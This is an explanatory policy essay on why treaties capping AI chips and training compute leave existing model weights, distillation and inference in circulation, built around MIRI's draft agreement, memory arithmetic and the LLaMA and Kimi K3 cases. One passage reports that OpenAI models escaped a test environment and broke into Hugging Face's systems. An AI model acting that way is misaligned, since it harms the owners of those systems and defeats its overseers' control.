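# Existing model weights and distillation under treaties that limit AI inputs

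## What input limits restrict and what a trained model is

Some proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence would limit the inputs needed to build large AI models: specialised chips, the factories that make them, a great deal of electricity, and weeks or months of computation. Capping any of these restricts the models that developers have yet to build, but it does not remove the models that already exist. Those would remain on their makers' servers and, where the makers had published them, on the disks of anyone who had downloaded a copy. People could go on running these models, modifying them and using them to train cheaper ones, unless the treaty also restricted this.

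Treaty drafters choose to limit inputs because hardware is easier to monitor than software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, has drafted a treaty that does this. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while the supply chain for AI chips has a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

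No treaty that limits AI inputs is in force. The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is a Council of Europe convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which had 21 signatories in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It caps neither chips nor training. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an input limit, have only got as far as talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human taking part in the decision. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) mentions no joint cap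 on chips or training, but reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened limits that same week on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Export controls are a kind of input limit, but one government imposes them on a rival and can lift them at any time.

### From training run to file

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the text a user types in. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does. The developer stores them in a file whose size is the number of weights times the space each one takes, so 500 billion weights at one byte each make a 500-gigabyte file. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* estimates that the weights of the most advanced models take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. A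 model is called open-weight when its developer lets anyone download the file and run it on their own computers.

Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. The developer's software feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. It does not change the weights, so the file is the same after a million conversations as it was before the first.

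One arithmetic operation on a computer is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and developers measure training runs by how many they use. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six FLOP per weight for every token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Inference takes about two FLOP per weight for every token the model reads or writes. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 1.7 trillion tokens of training text. Training it costs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP, which is roughly 10^24. Writing an answer of a thousand tokens costs about 2 × 10^14. For the price of the training run, the developer could have had five billion such answers. (This assumes a model that uses all its weights for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them, which lowers both figures.)

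Developers usually keep training a model after the first large run. Any such further training is called post-training, and it turns a raw predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions, writes working code or refuses certain requests. Fine-tuning is post-training on a comparatively small set of examples, and it is cheap enough that outsiders routinely do it to open-weight models.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer might ask an expensive model a few hundred thousand questions, then train a small model to imitate its answers. The developer pays for the teacher's answers and the student's training, but not for the far larger training run that produced the teacher.

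A file of model weights is an odd thing to regulate because, unlike the electricity and chips used to produce it, it does not wear out with use. Electricity is gone once a data centre has used it. Chips last only a few years, so a country that can no longer buy new ones will see its stock shrink. A limit on either therefore tightens over time, even for someone who started with plenty. The disk holding the weights can fail, but a copy on a second disk is exactly as good as the original. A model's knowledge of the news goes out of date, but it remains just as good at finding flaws in old software.

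A cap on chips does eventually limit the use of existing models in one way, because models need hardware to run and hardware ages. How much treaty drafters can rely on this depends on how much hardware a model needs. If an existing model runs on a small fraction of the world's chips, the stock would have to shrink for a very long time before anyone noticed a shortage.

### The argument that limits leave existing capability in place

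These facts combine into an argument that anyone drafting an input limit has to meet.

1. Input limits act on what developers use after the limits take effect.
2. Weights persist, and copying them costs almost nothing.
3. Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it took.
4. Developers can pass a model's capability on to cheaper models.
5. So input limits leave the capability that developers have already achieved in circulation.

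Premise 1 is close to a definition, and a treaty can avoid it only by including a rule other than an input limit. The treaty could require owners to delete old models or lock them away, or it could restrict what owners do with them. Drafters choose among such rules last, because the choice depends on whether the other premises hold.

The evidence for premise 2 is strongest for models whose weights are already public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the regulation of open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall a model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. The weights are also easy to copy, since a 500-gigabyte file takes a little over an hour to send at one gigabit per second and the sender keeps the original. If a company keeps its weights private, their size gives some protection against theft, and MIRI notes that the developer Anthropic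 limits outgoing bandwidth as one of its defences. A treaty might then have to deal with only a handful of copies in known buildings. To test the premise, we therefore need to list which models exist and who holds them, and find out whether an inspector could ever confirm that the last copy of a model was gone.

The five-billion-answer calculation supports premise 3, but it doesn't account for the memory that chips need to hold the model. A drafter has to work out how much memory particular models need, and then ask whether a treaty could keep track of machines just large enough to run them.

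Premise 4 is the most open to dispute. A student that imitates its teacher well on school mathematics may be very bad at running a long software project, and closing that gap could take many resources or few. Only measurement will settle what distillation passes on, but policymakers are not waiting for it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it appeared to match the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* opens with that release and the argument it started over whether China had found a fundamentally better way to build AI. A year later, as the essay's title indicates, part of the American debate had shifted to how to penalise distillation.

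The conclusion may even be too weak, because it covers only capability "already achieved", and post-training can raise a model's capability after the treaty begins. A drafter must therefore also determine how much an owner could improve an old model while obeying whatever training limit applies.

Input limits can still work if the danger lies in models much stronger than today's, even if a treaty leaves today's models in circulation. MIRI's drafters took roughly this view. In August 2025, they wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They also conceded that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, rules on training are no longer enough, and that controls on inference would be more invasive. Existing models therefore matter more the later a treaty starts, because they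 will be more capable by then.

### The draft agreement and its thresholds

MIRI's draft is specific enough to check these premises against. The institute's Technical Governance Team published the fifteen-article draft in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and a technical body under the two governments would track chips, monitor training and adjust the limits. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, so it does more than limit inputs, but its main numerical limits are on computation and chips.

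| What the draft covers | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Any post-training run, including all training of pre-treaty models | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run below the bans | Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
| A cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or above 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

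An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

The drafters chose the chip limit and the training limits to fit each other. Sixteen H100s, roughly the most an undeclared cluster can have, could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the post-training limit of 10^23 in about ten weeks, but would need two years to reach 10^24, the limit for training from scratch. These times assume 8-bit numbers and chips working at half their peak speed, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic.

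The memory limit is a later addition. The original text limited only computing capacity, so an evader could have spread a training run over thousands of small clusters, each under the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that adding the memory limit, which equals the combined memory of sixteen H100s, nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

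MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* does not claim much precision for its limits, because how much computation a dangerous model would take is fundamentally uncertain. MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft agreement limits training FLOP instead. It sets the limit below what developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer who obeyed the draft could not train DeepSeek-V3 again but could go on using it, since MIRI saw no feasible way to stop people running weights that are already public.

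The draft's definition of post-training determines what that developer could do to DeepSeek-V3. It covers "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", where pre-training is the first large run, and "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". The second part puts all training of a pre-treaty model under the limit of 10^23 FLOP. Otherwise, a company could resume the first run of a half-finished pre-treaty model and claim the larger allowance of 10^24 FLOP. Renaming a fine-tuned model would not raise its limit either, because further fine-tuning is still training after pre-training. An earlier version of the text, on the website If Anyone Builds It, has the same two-part definition with "Treaty" in place of "Agreement".

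The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights. Inference does not change the weights, so the FLOP thresholds do not limit how much anyone runs an old model. A student model that a developer trains from scratch after the treaty starts seems to count as a new model with an allowance of 10^24 FLOP, even if all its training text came from a pre-treaty teacher. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who could approve only runs that use techniques on an agreed list. The drafters count data generation among the techniques they mean to control, but the draft leaves open whether distillation would be on the list.

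The draft gives each country 120 days to submit a register of its large chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers. The post-training limit depends on when a model was created, so to apply it an inspector would also need to know which models existed on the day the agreement took effect.

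## Listing the models that exist and who holds copies

No authority keeps a complete list of AI models, though two keep partial ones. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission is reviewing that threshold, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, and developers who put models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. In China, companies must file generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. A treaty drafter could start from both lists, but the European threshold is too high to cover DeepSeek-V3, and an inspector could learn little from a Chinese service filing about where the weights are.

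A treaty register would also have to identify the model files. Developers could supply a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters computed from the file's entire contents. If two files have the same hash, an inspector can be confident that they are identical. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and so does quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Inspectors could therefore use the hashes to identify exact copies of an old model, but not modified versions.

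The drafter would record the holders of the weights alongside the model's hash, because an order to delete or lock away a model must be addressed to someone.

| Who holds the weights | Likely number of full copies | Who could receive an order | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who downloaded them | Thousands, for a popular model | The developer, download sites, companies that host the model | Private copies and modified versions |
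| One developer | Dozens to thousands, in a few data centres | The developer | Forgotten backups, copies that staff made |
| A developer and its cloud hosts or customers | The same again at each large host, one or two at each customer | Every party to the contracts | Whether a customer made another copy |
| Someone who leaked or stole them | One, or thousands if the thief published them | Sites that carry a public leak; for a secret theft, nobody | Often, that the theft happened at all |
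| A developer that has not released the model | A few of the final weights, plus many saved training states | The developer | Whether the model exists |

Companies don't publish how many copies they hold, so the second column is a rough estimate inferred from how they store and run models. Even a model that never leaves its developer exists in many copies. The chips that run it need the weights in their own memory, and a popular service uses many groups of chips in parallel, each holding a full copy of the weights. But the developer knows where these copies are and can wipe them.

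Developers lose some of that control when they share their models. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and some developers, such as the French company Mistral, also install models on customers' own servers. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a strong model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models. The leaked copy was quantised, so its hash would not have matched that of Mistral's original.

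A theft can be harder to notice than a leak because the thief copies the model and leaves the original in place, and an intelligence agency that stole a model would have no reason to publish it. The number of holders a developer declares is therefore a minimum.

Unreleased models are the hardest to list. Training software regularly saves the model's state so that a hardware fault doesn't ruin weeks of work. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Each saved state, or checkpoint, is itself a model, and late checkpoints perform nearly as well as the final model, so a developer could declare and delete the final weights but lose very little by keeping the previous day's checkpoint.

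Outsiders usually learn of an unreleased model when its developer mentions it, sometimes under pressure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to ComplexDiscovery, one of them was an unreleased successor to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. A state laboratory might never disclose anything. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. The draft agreement's register of chip clusters would help inspectors spot future secret models, but it would start too late to show what those clusters had already trained.

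### Meta's LLaMA leak

A model can move from one row of the table to another within days. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied, and its licence forbade commercial use. On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the files. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it on to others. At two bytes per weight, all four models together take up about 236 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

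Meta kept giving approved researchers access, and sent takedown notices to sites that carried the weights or helped people get them. GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed a script that downloaded the files. The notices worked on companies that had legal departments and stood to lose something by ignoring them, but had little effect on the torrent, which stays available as long as anyone who has the files keeps sharing them.

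Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had fine-tuned the same model into an assistant called Alpaca for less than $600. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak. In July, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most businesses to use. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, credits Meta with helping to popularize open-weight language models that year.

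Meta knew exactly whom it had approved, but this didn't help it get the weights back. Still, the case is a weak test of what a treaty could do, because Meta relied on copyright notices, LLaMA was not dangerous enough for any government to threaten people who kept it, and after July the company had little reason to keep pursuing copies of an inferior model.

### Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own services, and published the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, only Moonshot held the weights, which it had promised to release, and an order to the company could still have stopped the release. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model so far.

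Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish the weights. Krywko reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on hardware they have already paid for. He added that American export controls make this strategy more attractive to Chinese laboratories, though they don't fully explain it. A developer short of chips has a motive to publish its weights, so a treaty that caps chips could increase the number of copies it has to cover.

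Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on the day of release that Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot stores most of the weights at four bits each, and these take up about 1.4 terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the whole model in about three and a half hours, and a two-terabyte portable drive can hold it.

Moonshot's licence lets people download, run and modify K3, but requires large consumer products to credit the model. A company that sells access to models must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. This requirement gives Moonshot a list of its biggest commercial hosts, and a register could use a similar one. Smaller hosts need no permission. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own price.

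Downloads of earlier models suggest how many private copies there might be. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, passed 400,000 downloads in a month, according to KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025). The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* later showed 5.35 million, apparently also downloads. Hugging Face counts requests for files, so one company's automated systems can add thousands to the total, and many requests never fetch the full weights. But if only one in a thousand of those 5.35 million left a complete copy, there would be more than 5,000 copies of K2.5.

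By 4 August, a Hugging Face user other than Moonshot had also uploaded K3's weight files, about 17 gigabytes each, with the text of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. A third account hosts a similar page, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, which recorded 20 downloads in a month. An order that named only Moonshot's page would leave both of these up. There is also no reliable count of derivatives, which are versions that others have fine-tuned or quantised. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but anyone who wants to hide it can leave it out.

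Moonshot itself made the best-known derivative, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and released its weights in early November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the same total of 2.8 trillion weights and reports further training for coding, financial research and long tasks. Huawei announced that the new model would run on its chips. A register that listed K3 in July would have needed a second entry by November.

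### What the US government considered and did

American officials were looking for ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models well before K3. iFeng's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Axios, describes several plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names, and drafted a rule against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed that the models were safe and accepted liability for incidents. None of these plans took effect, because some officials feared they would hold back innovation.

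The US again considered listing Chinese firms in June 2026. An interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 others, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). On 22 July, while K3's weights were still unpublished, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from an Anthropic model and of using restricted Nvidia chips. A Moonshot executive had denied the distillation charge the day before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

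Moonshot published the weights five days later. At the end of July, ComplexDiscovery reported that all these measures were still only threats. It also pointed out that an Entity List designation mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company, so it would do little about a file that Americans had already downloaded. The administration set up a voluntary programme to review powerful models before release, but it apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). In November, Moonshot could still distribute K3.1 Pro through Hugging Face, an American company.

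The US government had a very clear warning, including a date, and did not stop the release. It may have been more unwilling than unable to act. It could have restricted American hosts and download sites, but not Moonshot, which could have published the same files from a server in China.

### How many models there are

MIRI put the number of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP at 50 to 100 in mid-2025. That number is now too low, and so is the estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI lists estimates of models' training computation, and at least ten models released between July 2025 and January 2026 exceed 10^24 FLOP. Seven of the ten have open weights, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24. The other three, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, also exceed 10^25 FLOP.

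The true increase is larger, because the table has no training compute estimate for many of the strongest models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers do not disclose it. By late 2026 the number of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP is probably well over a hundred, but that is a guess. A treaty could produce an actual count only by requiring developers to open their records.

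K3 is an example of how little outsiders can determine by calculation. At six FLOP per active weight per token, K3's training would pass 10^24 FLOP after 1.6 trillion tokens and 10^25 after 16 trillion. Developers of large models now routinely use far more than 1.6 trillion tokens, so K3 certainly belongs on the longer list. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for K3, the first training run took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a modest amount of post-training would be enough to put K3 on the shorter list too.

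A drafter would also have to define what counts as one model. Moonshot built both K2 Thinking and K2.5 by training K2 further, and Epoch AI's table lists them separately. Giving every later version its own entry would fill the register with near-duplicates. If the register had one entry per original training run, K2.5 would be listed only as part of K2, even though Moonshot spent about as much computation on the later version as on the original.

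Most of the open-weight models in the table took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can also download, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 times the draft agreement's limit.

### How far public models trail private ones

What the public models can do matters more than how many models exist, and several groups have tried to measure how far the public ones lag behind the best closed models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the score of the best open one. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

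The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests in five subject areas and reports the results on a scale where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them after such a gain. In May 2026, CAISI put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Overall, it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

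The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models with earlier closed ones and found that the open models' lag in finding and exploiting software flaws had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

| Measured by | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average | 3 months |
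| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 (from Digital Watch) | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

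Some of the disagreement comes from what each group measures. Epoch AI averages the gap over several months, using whichever open model is best at the time, while CAISI measures it for a single model on its release day. They also use different tests. All the general figures predate K3, whose release narrowed the gap. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 on its index, about three points behind the strongest closed model. GLM-5.2 had scored 51. CAISI and its British counterpart also found K3 better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks.

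The lag shows how much a treaty rule on private weights could still achieve. If an agreement had taken effect in mid-June 2026 and every developer had deleted its closed models that day, the world would still have had GLM-5.2, which roughly matched what OpenAI was selling six months earlier. The deletion would have removed about half a year of progress, which may matter a great deal if the dangerous advances came in that period. A training limit could also make the gap last, because open models normally catch up through new training runs, but leaks, distillation and post-training could still narrow it.

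### The dispute over releasing weights

Three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatory companies that day. A later version, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

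The signatories argue that open weights let companies and universities use advanced AI without paying a few suppliers for every task, and that competition then lowers prices. They concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a closed developer would miss. Many of the signatories also stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run downloaded models.

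Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, he wrote, or affect a model that an authoritarian state kept for itself. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter mainly about defence. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, he argued, but producing and distributing a vaccine takes years, so giving both sides the same model could favour the attacker.

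Each side could cite events from 2026. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain a break-in by OpenAI's models, because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Z.ai had anticipated some of the danger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The company then released them under a licence with almost no conditions.

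*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a paper from April 2026, objects to restrictions for a different reason, that they drive the use of models out of sight. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, accepts that a ban would push dangerous models underground but thinks this would be a success, because most people would lose interest in a model they could get only on the dark web. He also doubts that determined users could easily get around a ban, since they usually need a download site or a cloud company, and the law can reach both. He compares a ban to gun laws, which governments enforce even though some criminals keep their guns.

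MacCarthy's argument is stronger for K3 than for LLaMA, because few people own a machine that can run a 1.56-terabyte model. It is weaker for hosts abroad, which MacCarthy admits American law can't easily reach. He proposes cooperating with China. A treaty that both the United States and China joined would provide that cooperation, but it wouldn't cover hosts in countries that stayed out.

The best evidence of who holds copies of which models comes from download counts, hosting offers and the notes that uploaders attach to modified models. This evidence is public only because holding the models is legal. Once a government announces a ban, people who intend to keep their copies will stop leaving such traces. Drafters who want a usable inventory should therefore collect the evidence before the negotiations become public.

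## Working out what it takes to run an existing model, and whether a treaty can control it

A copy of a model's weights is useful only to someone with a machine that can hold and run them. A treaty that monitors large data centres can also control inference for models that need one to run. If a model can run on a few chips in a university basement, drafters have to decide whether to monitor sites that small. Two short formulas and a few published numbers are enough to work out what kind of machine a model needs.

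### Memory and computation

The first formula gives the memory a model needs:

memory in bytes ≈ (number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8) + working memory

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Working memory holds intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so the chips don't have to reprocess the whole text each time they add a token. It grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations the chips handle at once. For one user asking short questions, it is small compared with the weights, but for a service running hundreds of long tasks at once, it can take up more space than the weights.

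The second formula gives the computation. It is the earlier rule of thumb for inference, applied only to the weights in use:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × number of weights the model uses for that token

The two operations are multiplying each weight by a number derived from the text and adding the result to a running total.

Many recent models, called "mixture-of-experts" models, use only part of their weights for each token. Their developers divide most of the model into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. According to TechNode, one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses less than 4% of its weights for each token. The next token may need different experts, so the chips have to keep all of them in memory. The design saves a great deal of computation but no memory, so memory is usually the harder requirement to meet for large models.

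Quantisation reduces the memory needed to run a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers traditionally used 16 bits per weight, and many now use eight or four. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software splits the weights into small blocks, stores a scaling factor for each block, and rounds every weight in the block to the nearest of 16 levels. This shrinks the file to about a quarter of its 16-bit size. Rounding makes the model slightly worse, but developers can train a model to tolerate it, and both OpenAI and Moonshot have published models with most of the weights at about four bits. Below four bits, quality usually drops faster.

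### Three models against the draft's memory limit

The draft agreement limits an undeclared cluster to 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the memory attached to AI chips. The table applies the formulas to three open-weight models and leaves out working memory.

| Model | Weights | Weights used per token | FLOP per token | Memory at 4 bits | Share of 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 5 billion | 1 × 10^10 | 60 GB | 5% |
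| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 6.4 × 10^10 | 500 GB | 39% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1 × 10^11 | 1,400 GB | 109% |

The published files are somewhat larger, because developers keep some weights at higher precision. They are about 65 GB for gpt-oss-120b and 595 GB for K2.5. K3's files are 1.56 TB, and K3.1 Pro's would be the same size if Moonshot stores the new model the same way.

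Anyone with a single H100, which has 80 GB of memory, can therefore run gpt-oss-120b, and an undeclared cluster can easily hold K2.5. K3.1 Pro is too large for an undeclared cluster, so anyone who wanted to keep the whole model in accelerator memory at four bits would need a declared and monitored site.

That result seems to be accidental. The draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), aims the memory limit at distributed training across many small clusters and doesn't present it as a restriction on running models. Its effect on K3.1 Pro is inferred from the arithmetic above, but it is real. AMD's MI300X chip has 192 GB of memory and about 1.3 times the computing capacity of an H100. Twelve of them would have stayed just under the original limit, which counted only computing capacity,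 and their 2,304 GB of memory could easily have held K3.1 Pro.

The margin is too thin for a drafter to rely on, because the limit excludes K3.1 Pro in one format and the holder of the weights chooses the format. 1,280 GB allows about 3.7 bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, so a three-bit version would fit, with some loss of quality.

K2.5 fits on an undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s, with about 680 GB left for working memory. It needs roughly 70 kilobytes of this for each token it is handling, or 7 GB for a task involving 100,000 tokens of text, about the length of a novel. The cluster could therefore work on nearly a hundred such tasks at once. To add a token to every task, the chips have to read through their memory, and an H100 can read its full 80 GB about 40 times a second. The cluster would thus write at most 40 tokens a second on each task, several times faster than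 a person reads. Real software might manage half of that.

Training K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of sixteen H100s can run a hundred copies of K2.5 but would have needed more than eleven years to train it, based on the drafters' estimate of the cluster's training speed.

Running the hundred copies would use less than 2% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. H100-equivalents count operations per second, so they are a poor measure of how much inference a collection of chips can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models on long tasks that they carry out largely by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. A treaty that held the number of H100-equivalents constant could still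 let the number of running copies rise, as owners replaced old chips with ones that have more and faster memory.

### Smaller models and falling prices

The three examples describe fixed files, but the amount of hardware needed to run a model of a given ability has been falling quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, a 32-billion-weight model from the South Korean company LG scored 74% in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

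Epoch warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. The finding is also more than a year old. Epoch's later estimate of a four-month lag covers open-weight models of any size, including some that would need dozens of gaming cards. If the old lag still holds, a gaming card bought today can run a model comparable to the best models from between December 2025 and June 2026.

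The gaming card became more useful because developers trained new models for it, not because old models got smaller. Epoch lists GPT-4 with an estimated 1.8 trillion weights and a GPQA Diamond score of 31% in June 2023. Two years later, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 62% with about 22 billion weights. GPT-4 itself would still take up 900 GB at four bits per weight. A treaty that restricts training would therefore restrict this kind of improvement.

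How far the draft would restrict training such a small model depends on the model's design. LG reportedly trained its model on about 14 trillion tokens, which at six FLOP per weight per token comes to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the 10^24 FLOP threshold for the draft's ban. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is nearly the same size, and its July 2025 version slightly outscored o1 on the composite index that Epoch used. But it uses only about 3.3 billion weights per token, so even 36 trillion tokens of training come to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft would not ban a run of that size outright, but inspectors would have to approve it.

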